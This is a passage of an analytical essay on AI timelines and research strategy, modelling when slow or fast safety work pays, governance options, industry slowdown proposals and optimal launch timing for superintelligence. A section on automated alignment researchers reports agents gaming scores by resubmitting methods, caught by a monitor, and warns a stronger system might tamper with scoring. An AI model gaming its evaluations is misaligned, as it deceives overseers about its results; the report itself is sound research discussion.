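Ord's main claim is that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts disagree and most are individually very unsure. He warns against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because that will probably happen only when it is too late to do much.

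Ord recommends checking how much of a project's value remains after allowing for the chance that it comes too late. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to find a publisher and readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps 80% of its value. He used to think there was no time to write another book, but now considers that a mistake. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an impact, it remains the best in about half of cases after allowing for the deadline, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

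A late deadline also leaves more time for circumstances to change. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading AI companies, the core technology and the politics of regulation may all be different. Such changes affect u, the chance that people use a successful result. A safety method designed around one company's current systems could work in 2035 but have no users, so slow projects should depend less on present circumstances than fast ones.

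Some readers accept Ord's broad range of dates but think most people should still plan for the early part of it. One commenter on *Broad Timelines*, who sees a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, argues that each person's work makes more difference if AGI comes soon. Few people work on the problem today, but many more will have joined if AGI comes late. The commenter also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous and easier to plan for, because less will have changed.

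This amounts to giving the early dates extra weight before averaging. With Ord's probabilities, Slow loses its lead over Fast if a success before 2038 is worth more than about one and a half times as much as a later one. Ord agrees that early work has this advantage and that it can matter more than the risk of finishing late. For anyone who finds a factor of two plausible, Fast is the better choice even with Ord's broad timelines.

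The reply is that slow work has advantages that appear only if the deadline is late. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give to effective charities, in 2009. More than 10,000 people have joined since, and he reckons that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. New research fields can grow in the same way. A planner who ignores the possibility of a late deadline would never start such projects, and nobody could make up for that by rushing them later. So if ordinary work is less valuable under a late deadline because many more people will be working on the problem, some of them will be there because of earlier slow work.

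In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, Ord recommends that people specialise within a balanced portfolio, so each person need not spread their effort across all dates. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain. Mowshowitz similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or leaves nothing to fall back on should AGI come later.

### What an extra year is worth

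Governments and companies can move this deadline, at least in principle. Each extra year adds the amount by which a strategy's success curve rises in that year:

| The deadline moves | Gain for Fast | Gain for Slow |
|---|---|---|
| from year 1 to year 2 | 6.9 points | 0 |
| from year 5 to year 6 | 2.5 points | 5.2 points |
| from year 10 to year 11 | 0.7 points | 3.7 points |
| from year 20 to year 21 | 0.1 points | 1.9 points |

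Once Slow has finished its five years of preparation, delaying the deadline and running Slow each make the other more valuable. An extra year after year 10 raises Slow's chance of success as much as increasing the probability that its idea is workable from 80% to 93%. The same year helps Fast only as much as increasing the probability that its idea is workable from 40% to less than 41%, so a funder who backs only Fast has little reason to pay for a delay.

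If AGI is very close, the pattern reverses, and an extra year helps Fast considerably but doesn't help Slow, which needs several extra years to have any chance.

When the deadline is random, the planner can instead compare hazard rates, meaning the chance that AGI arrives in a given year. Cutting that chance from 10% to 5% raises Fast's chance of success from 29% to 33% and Slow's from 19% to 36%, so the better strategy depends on whether the planner expects this slowdown. *AI 2027*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, assumes it won't happen.

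We can roughly estimate how much time a policy would add. Suppose the computing power behind the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms contribute another threefold gain each year. If governments froze the largest runs at their present size, only better algorithms would drive progress. A system that had been five years away would then be about twelve years away, and one ten years away would be about 24. In the second case, Slow's chance of success would rise from 23% to 57%.

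The estimate treats the two sources of progress as separate. Researchers may need ever larger runs to find better algorithms, in which case a freeze would gain more time. A freeze would gain less if companies shifted spending from computing power to algorithms. It can also backfire, for instance if chips keep improving and companies use them all at once when the freeze ends.

### Three ways to govern the deadline

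People who work on AI governance mostly favour one of three broad strategies, and these differ in what they do to the deadline. *Cooperative development* uses national and international rules to keep trustworthy developers ahead, and relies on their AI systems to protect everyone against dangerous ones. *Strategic advantage* has the United States or a group of allies take over AI development and speed it up, so that they reach advanced AI before anyone else. A *global moratorium* stops AI development above a certain level until researchers know how to continue safely. One comparison matches them to the difficulty of alignment and the time left:

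| Alignment | AGI in under 5 years | AGI in 5 to 20 years | AGI in over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderately hard | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with much stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

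Cooperative development needs time, because laws and treaties take years to build and competitors are most tempted to break them when AGI is near. Given enough time, it does best even if alignment is very hard, because there is time for a breakthrough. Strategic advantage suits short timelines, because speeding up loses less time when little is left. But if alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who builds AGI first, because nobody could control it. If AGI is as close as 2027, the comparison leans towards a moratorium even when alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

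The strategies also differ in how easily governments could change course. Governments that cooperate on development can tighten restrictions step by step until they reach a moratorium. A country that has raced for strategic advantage would find it much harder to win back its rivals' trust. In this comparison, all three strategies are possible, but a moratorium is the hardest to bring about.

An important objection is that nobody knows which row of the table applies. Choosing the strategy that suits the most likely difficulty repeats the mistake of planning for the median date. If the very hard case ends in extinction, even a modest chance of that case may be enough to favour a moratorium.

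We can estimate the strength of this objection with the break-even formula from the previous section. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is so hard that AGI on the present schedule ends in disaster, and that otherwise all goes well. A moratorium that gave researchers an even chance of solving the hard case would raise the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 95%. That gain would justify a delay of up to ln(0.95/0.90)/r, which is 54 years at a discount rate of 0.1% but less than two years at 3%. The objection is therefore very strong for people who give future generations nearly full weight, and much weaker for people who discount at ordinary rates. It also depends on the moratorium holding, because the risk could rise if only the more careful countries stopped.

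### The case for "an extra year or two"

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers spent it on alignment.

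In the terms used here, he claims that the success curve for alignment research has become steep. If AGI is one year away, two more years would raise Fast's chance of success from 9% to 21% and leave Slow's at zero. His argument therefore supports research in which people can learn quickly from existing systems. Unless AGI is already some way off, it gives little support to the kind of work Soares has in mind, which has steps that take decades.

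Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that giving evaluators access does not slow progress, and that every step that would slow it depends on others.

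Anthropic has since slowed down a little by itself. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it would put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees will follow, but smaller research projects continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. UA.News reports that he also suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

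The delay is at least six weeks. If AGI were a year away and the whole industry waited that long, Fast's chance of success would rise from 8.8% to 9.7%. But the deadline depends on which developer reaches AGI first. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that slows down alone can therefore move the deadline by a few months at most, and only if it is in the lead. All the American companies together could gain perhaps six to twelve months before Chinese developers caught up. To gain a year or two, they would need China to slow down as well, or a longer lead. Amodei wants both, through talks with China and continued limits on its access to advanced chips.

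Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that only the first reason concerns who else would stop, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone. He also says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and reports that outside evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access that the companies promised. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman answered the essay within hours with their own proposal. Developers would have to show that the safeguards for each new level of capability work before their AI could pass that level. Unlike Amodei, Altman and Brockman did not say what part the government should play or what would happen to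 a company that broke the rules.

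## When AI progress changes both the research and the deadline

Slower AI progress would give alignment researchers more time but weaker tools. The systems that bring AGI closer already write code and run experiments for safety researchers, so capability progress can shorten the time the research takes as well as the time available for it. A planner who accounts for only one of these effects will misjudge faster AI progress, being too pessimistic if they count only the earlier deadline and too optimistic if they count only the faster research.

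Both changes are easier to handle if the planner counts work instead of years. One unit of work is the research that a field completes in a year at today's speed. Safety research succeeds if it completes the units it needs before capability research completes the units that lead to AGI. If AI speeds up both fields by the same factor, even one that changes from year to year, they finish sooner but in the same order, so a plan that would have succeeded still does.

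Suppose safety research needs 10 units and capability research needs 12. At today's speeds, safety finishes two years early. Now suppose that from year 4 onwards AI doubles the speed of safety research and triples the speed of capability research. Safety then has 6 units left and capabilities have 8:

- Safety finishes at 4 + 6/2 = year 7
- Capabilities finish at 4 + 8/3 = year 6.7

AGI arrives four months before the safety work is complete, so the plan fails.

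Safety research did not need to match the threefold speed-up. It had three quarters as much work left as capability research, so it needed only three quarters of the speed-up, or a factor of 2.25, to draw level. In general, safety finishes first if

safety speed-up / capability speed-up > safety work left / capability work left

The starting date also matters. If the same speed-ups begin after year 6, the plan succeeds, because the safety team has less work left relative to its rival. At year 8, for example, the safety team has 2 units left and its rival has 4, so a safety speed-up half as large as the capability speed-up would be enough for a tie.

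Equal speed-ups can still do harm by shrinking the margin in calendar time. If AI triples both speeds from year 4, safety finishes in year 6 and capabilities in year 6.7, so the two-year margin becomes eight months. If developers need a year to check and adopt the safety result, they would have enough time on the original schedule but not on the faster one.

The same calculation applies to Fast and Slow. Suppose AGI is 20 units of capability work away. At today's speeds, Fast has a 40% chance of success and Slow has 51%. With the unequal speed-ups from year 4, AGI arrives after 9.3 years, by which time safety researchers have done 14.7 units of work. Fast's chance falls to 39% and Slow's to 38%. Fast loses little because nearly all of its chance of success comes within those 14.7 units.

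Slow does worse if AI cannot shorten its preparation. If AI triples the speed of all other research from the start but the preparation still takes five years, AGI arrives after 6.7 years and Slow's chance of success falls to 23%. Serial steps of the kind Soares describes are therefore most harmful when other research speeds up.

### When it pays to wait for better tools

If tools are improving quickly, a team may finish sooner by starting later. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when this is true for a long calculation.

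Suppose a task would take N years at today's speed, available speed doubles every d years, and the team keeps whatever speed it has on the day it starts. If it waits s years, it finishes at

T(s) = s + N × 2^(−s/d)

Waiting adds to the first term and shrinks the second. At the outset, each year of waiting shortens the task by N × ln 2/d years, so waiting pays only if this is more than one year:

N > d/ln 2

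Suppose a task would take N years if started now, and the doubling time is d years. Waiting gets the task finished sooner only if N is more than about 1.44 doubling times. In that case, the best wait is (d/ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2/d) years, and the task then takes d/ln 2 years, whatever the value of N.

Gottbrath and colleagues used the version of Moore's law in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, waiting to start brings an earlier finish only if the calculation would take more than 26 months on a current computer. A calculation that would take 41.2 months is best started after a year, and it finishes about three months sooner than if the team had begun at once. Longer calculations gain more. One that would take ten years is best postponed for 3.3 years, and it is then finished in 5.5 years, including the wait.

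Waiting works only if the trend continues. *Simulations* (2012) applies the same rule to scientific computing, but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. A team that waits for a faster computer that never arrives loses the time it spent waiting.

Space travellers face the same choice, because a faster ship that leaves later may overtake a crew that sets off today. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called the problem an incentive trap and its solution the "wait calculation". Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his figures for a journey of six light years, assuming growth of 1.4% a year. On those figures, a crew would arrive earliest by leaving about 635 years from now, when the trip would take 145 years.

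A 145-year trip fits the formula for computers if ship speeds double about every century. An economy growing 1.4% a year doubles every 50 years, so ship speeds would grow half as fast as the economy. That would happen if the available energy grew with the economy and speed rose with the square root of that energy.

Kennedy considers it irrational to keep delaying for fear of being overtaken, because growth may change and make an earlier departure better. He also thinks a sudden leap in travel technology large enough to justify waiting is unlikely. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) examines the question for light-driven sails that could reach Alpha Centauri 20 years after launch. By the rule above, waiting would lead to an earlier arrival only if speeds were doubling in less than about 14 years.

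All of this depends on an assumption that Kennedy (2013) makes explicit: the voyagers' technology stays the same once they leave. Research teams can usually install new software and replace old models as they go. The work that such a team completes is the sum of its speeds over all the days it has been working, so a later start can only remove some of those days. The table shows a task of 20 units when tools double in speed every two years:

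| Plan | Finish |
|---|---|
| Start now with today's tools and never replace them | 20 years |
| Wait 5.6 years, then keep the tools of that date | 8.5 years |
| Wait 2 years, then start and adopt new tools as they appear | 6.3 years |
| Start now and adopt new tools as they appear | 6.0 years |

A team that can upgrade during the project will finish sooner if it doesn't wait, but the difference is small. A two-year delay postpones the finish by only four months, because the team would have done only a seventh of the work in those two years. A funder with no deadline might reasonably accept the later finish to save about 1.7 years of salaries, since the team would work for 4.3 years instead of 6. A funder in a race should start at once, especially if part of the work will not get faster.

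Some research does resemble the spacecraft. A team that spends years studying the inner workings of one AI model in detail may have to start again when a new model replaces it. If tools double in speed every two years, a project like this that would take longer than about 2.9 years may be worth postponing.

### Which work to do early

Better tools are only one reason why an hour of work may be worth more later. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) compares work done early with work done late. He called the main argument for delay *nearsightedness*, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to reduce it. A researcher could spend ten years on AI safety and then learn that she had studied the wrong part of the problem, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the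 problem anyway.

Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Four other effects favour early work:

- *Course setting* is finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and redirecting it. The sooner this happens, the less effort goes to waste.
- *Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. People who make it early have longer to use it.
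- *Growth* is work that produces more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year can buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of later work.
- *Serial depth* is the number of steps that must follow one another. A long chain needs an early start.

Ord was least sure about serial depth. His examples from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, whereas Soares's model has 25-year chains. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse, and that growth levels off once the easiest people to reach have joined.

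He concluded that people should spend most of the following decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and turn to specific risks afterwards. That advice depended on AGI being far off. He cited a survey of 174 experts who on median gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. That decade is over, and his latest median estimate for transformative AI is only 12 years away. Researchers can now study systems that misbehave instead of guessing at them, and new recruits have less time to become useful. His reasoning therefore supports a larger share of direct research today than it did in 2014.

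Even then, Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns a field academic respect or attracts donors. Readers who commented on the version cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project went further. One argued that a movement needs real research to attract people who will do research, and that hands-on work teaches things that planning cannot.

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that direct work done now counts for more if AGI arrives before many others have joined. Ord later added this argument, a version of which also came up in response to *Broad Timelines*. A reader had objected to a similar argument, saying that whoever does the easiest work first leaves only harder work for those who follow, so the early worker's advantage cancels out. This objection is fair if the others arrive in time, but not if AGI comes first, which is the case Cotton-Barratt wants to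 insure against.

### What automated safety researchers have achieved

The speed-ups of two and three in the first example were invented, but experiments in which AI agents do safety research provide some evidence about real ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults that researchers already know how to measure. These included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

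For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way to retrain a small AI model, trained it for about half an hour on one processor, and posted the result where the others could build on it.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result on three to five benchmarks. They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they did not let the agents copy behaviour from a stronger model.

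By Anthropic's figures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten faults. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, these methods reduced almost every fault.

Chen and colleagues compared these results with ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers tackled, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

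The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals only 20%, but Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did just 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as a reason to let agents search for promising methods and have people refine them, rather than as a direct contest.

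Human ideas did not help the agents. They did about as well in 30 runs that began from a researcher's proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. They mostly settled on whatever the literature favoured. For example, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This agrees with Trammell's expectation that copies of one model will share blind spots, although scores still rose despite the lack of variety.

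An earlier experiment shows why success on small models may not carry over. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the possible improvement in seven days. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but it did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4, in statistical terms, when Anthropic tried it with its production training system. Anthropic tested only that one idea, with a simple scoring method, so the failure may not be typical.

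The August study partly addressed this doubt. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the scores, which probably inflated its result, and the audit covered only the ten chosen faults.

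A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a system that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the evidence better. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had also reported an agent that reduced known safety failures with little human help. All of this work comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, but the teams have released their code, so outsiders can repeat it.

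### Why safety research may speed up less

Work on known faults that already have benchmarks is the easiest part of safety research to automate. The agents in the August study could try so many ideas because each trial took half an hour. Five agents need about 30 rounds to make 150 attempts, which would take three months if the fault appeared only after a model had worked for three days. Chen and colleagues expect more such slow-to-appear faults as AI systems take on longer tasks, and they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

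*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) makes a broader case, based on the difference between *crisp* tasks, which have clear tests of success, and *fuzzy* ones, which do not. Capability researchers can train a model, measure it and adjust. But alignment researchers cannot safely release a powerful system to find out whether it will do serious harm, so they have to judge the risk from indirect evidence. The paper argues that people are systematically bad at many of these judgements, and that agents trained on human approval will learn to make the mistakes people are least likely to notice.

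They also point out that a large body of research produced by AI may contain less evidence than it appears to. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if one model produced all ten, and there is a 5% chance that it relied on a false assumption that makes every conclusion wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. A team that treated the studies as independent would believe it had enough evidence of safety when it did not.

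Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that such errors are unique to AI. Physicists accepted for decades that light travelled through an ether, until experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The August study avoids much of this problem because its tasks have benchmarks, so its success does not refute their argument.

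AI companies publish figures on how much their own research has sped up, but these figures do not separate safety research from capabilities research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but this figure does not measure results. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers and warns that safety may not keep pace.

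There are fewer outside checks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6 and earlier models. METR doubted Anthropic's use of staff surveys, because people find such questions hard to answer accurately, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but that estimate is about AI development as a whole. None of these figures establishes that safety research has sustained even a twofold speed-up.

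The part of the work that AI does not speed up limits the total gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law: if AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor k, the whole speeds up by

1/(1 − a + a/k)

Suppose AI makes 80% of capability research ten times faster, but only 50% of safety research, because the rest is fuzzy judgement. Capability research then speeds up by a factor of 3.6 and safety research by 1.8. In the race where safety needs 10 units of work and capability needs 12, with AI help from year 4, safety would finish about a year too late. The percentages are guesses, but the example shows that equally good tools can speed up two fields by very different amounts.

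If AGI is close, it makes sense for safety researchers to use the tools mainly on problems with quick tests, where the tools work best. With AGI two years away, tripling Fast's speed would raise its chance of success from 16% to 31%, while Slow would have no chance even at one and a half times its present speed. With AGI ten years away, tripling Fast's speed would add only three percentage points, because Fast would probably have succeeded by then at its present speed if it can work at all. Making Slow one and a half times as fast would add 16 points.

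Slowing capability research would also help safety research keep up, but partial restrictions may achieve less than they seem to. In August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of processors allocated to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59.2%, but the company's other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The figures do not show what the experiments were for, so some of that capacity may have gone to safety work.

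### Safety results that bring AGI closer

Some safety research also advances capabilities. This *spillover* makes it hard to tell whether a result helps overall. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) examines the principle that people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often disagree about which is which. For instance, a missile shield protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced the principle, favoured developing superintelligence early because it could help control dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen and others argue that some alignment work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer and may have done net harm.

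The success curve offers a way to test a particular result. Suppose the result raises the chance of success by Δ but brings the deadline D forward by δ years. The chance of success changes from F(D) to F(D − δ) + Δ. For a small δ, the loss from the earlier deadline is about δ × f(D), where f(D) is the slope of the success curve at the deadline. The result is therefore worth having only if

Δ > δ × f(D)

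The table shows how far a result that adds one percentage point can bring AGI forward before it does more harm than good:

| Deadline | If the planner relies on Fast | If the planner relies on Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 months | No limit, since Slow has no chance to lose |
| Year 6 | 5 months | 2 months |
| Year 10 | 13 months | 3 months |
| Year 20 | 6 years | 6 months |

Someone relying on Slow should be much stricter about spillover than someone relying on Fast, except when AGI is very close. The same publication can therefore be good for one research programme and bad for another in the same field.

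If the deadline is uncertain, the planner should average the slope over the possible dates. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in year 2 or year 20. At the average date, year 11, spillover lowers the chance of success by the deadline by 3.6 percentage points per year of acceleration for Slow and 0.6 for Fast. Averaging the slopes at the two possible dates instead gives 1.0 for Slow and 3.1 for Fast, so a planner who used the average date would wrongly conclude that Slow is more vulnerable.

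It is easy to overestimate δ. If another laboratory would have found the same result a month later, publishing it brings AGI forward by at most a month. Faster AI progress may also speed up safety research. A coding tool that made capability research 5% faster would bring a ten-year deadline forward by almost six months and lower Slow's chance of success by about 1.8 percentage points. But if the tool also made Slow's team 5% faster, the team would do as much work before AGI as it would have without the tool, so its chance would not change.

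Spillover can also raise u, the chance that people use a success. Suppose developers would use three quarters of Slow's successes, but nine tenths if the method also made their systems more useful. With a deadline at year 10, the version that makes systems more useful is better unless it brings AGI forward by nearly a year.

The test also applies to releasing the automated researchers' software. The software searches for training methods that raise benchmark scores, and anyone with the code could probably replace the safety benchmarks with capability ones. If the release brought a six-year deadline forward by one month, Slow's chance of success would fall by about 0.4 percentage points and Fast's by about 0.2. The release would be worthwhile if the safety research it made possible raised the chance of success by more than the earlier deadline lowered it.

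## How long to wait when waiting makes success likelier

A surgeon can operate on a patient today or wait for a safer technique, but the patient may die before it arrives. AI developers face a similar choice if they can launch a system at any time and further research keeps making the launch safer. They then have a single strategy and must choose when to use it.

In 2021, Binder proposed a rule for when to launch *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises the rule as waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, the yearly chance that some other disaster strikes first.

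Let a(t) be the chance that a launch in year t goes well, and h the background hazard. The chance of a good outcome is

e^(−ht) × a(t)

This keeps rising for as long as a′(t)/a(t) is greater than h. For example, if a launch today has an 80% chance of going well and each year of research adds one percentage point, the proportional improvement is 1.25% a year. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of another disaster is less than 1.25% a year. This is the break-even formula for discounting, applied to one short delay at a time, with h as the discount rate.

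The rule relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that developers can launch whenever they like and that nobody else launches first. It also assumes that a successful launch permanently ends all other risks, that a failed launch causes extinction, and that the only aim is to make success as likely as possible.

Fast and Slow can supply a(t). Suppose they are two programmes of safety research, that a launch goes well only if the research has succeeded by then, and that nobody can tell whether it has. The chance that a launch in year t goes well is then the height of the success curve, F(t), and the rule gives these dates:

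| Yearly chance of another disaster | Relying on Fast | Relying on Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch in year 22, with a 39% chance of a good outcome | Launch in year 68, with a 74% chance |
| 2.5% | Launch in year 10, with a 29% chance | Launch in year 24, with a 32% chance |
| 5% | Launch in year 7, with a 23% chance | Launch in year 18, with a 19% chance |

The background hazard therefore matters a great deal. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) tries to estimate it for humanity as a whole, starting from a guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. It takes the other risks from Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000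 each. Together they total roughly 0.002% a year, which gives almost no reason to hurry. The stronger reason to hurry is that people may soon develop other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology, that an aligned superintelligence could help control.

The 2022 report concludes that delay is worthwhile unless it raises the other risks by more than about 1% a year. Under Binder's rule the limit would be 2%, because another disaster prevents a good future only if the launch would have gone well, and at the start the chance of that is 50%.

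### Counting only people now alive

An individual's yearly chance of dying is far higher than humanity's chance of extinction. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and asks which launch date gives people now alive the most expected years of life. His basic model has four inputs:

- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch. He sets it at 1/40, so people have 40 years left on average.
- m1 is the death rate after a successful launch. He sets it at 1/1400, roughly the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, on the assumption that superintelligence would find ways to reverse ageing.
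- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a share g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise people's life expectancy whenever (1 − p0) × 1,400 is more than 40, so they should launch at any risk below about 97%.

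If they can also wait, they have to weigh what another year would bring. It lowers the risk by about r × p, where p is the current risk, and it gives people a year of ordinary life, which is a fraction m1 of the 1,400 years at stake. But a fraction m0 of them die before the launch, and they lose the longer life if the launch would have gone well. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two sides are equal:

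r × p + m1 = m0 × (1 − p)

This happens when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). The time it takes is Bostrom's solution:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 10% of its current level each year. Then r is 0.105, and people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, after about 8 months. Launching at once gives 1,120 expected years of life, and waiting the 8 months adds less than one year to that. Waiting five years would give about 27 fewer expected years than launching on the best date, a loss of 2.4%.

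Binder's rule gives a very different answer for the same research. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, the rule implies that humanity should wait about 29 years, until the risk is below 1%. The results differ mainly because Binder's rule counts only the end of humanity as a harm of waiting, while the other calculation counts the deaths of individuals.

### Why both fast and slow progress shorten the wait

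Bostrom's table of best delays, of which this is a part, shows the longest waits at intermediate rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
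| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

If research makes almost no progress, people who wait will die of other causes before the launch becomes much safer. If progress is very fast, it is worth waiting for a much lower risk, but the wait is short. Long waits make sense only if the initial risk is high and research reduces it steadily over many years.

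One entry in the full table in version 1.0 of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* looks like a copying error. The table lists 14.3 years as the best delay for a 95% risk that falls 1% a year, the same as for an 80% risk, but the formula gives about 31.4 years. It is worth checking whether a newer version corrects this. With the 31.4-year delay, which is the best delay under the model, launching would still carry a 69% risk of killing everyone.

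### Discounting can push either way

A higher discount rate can favour waiting here, although it always favoured the quicker strategy in the earlier comparison of Fast and Slow. At 3% a year, 40 expected years of ordinary life are worth about 18 years today, and the 1,400 expected after a successful launch are worth about 33. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much, so people have less reason to gamble the years they already expect. For someone choosing between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

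The effect reverses if superintelligence also makes life much better, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement. These are the best delays for an initial risk of 50% that falls 10% a year:

| Discount rate | Life after launch is as good as now | Life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
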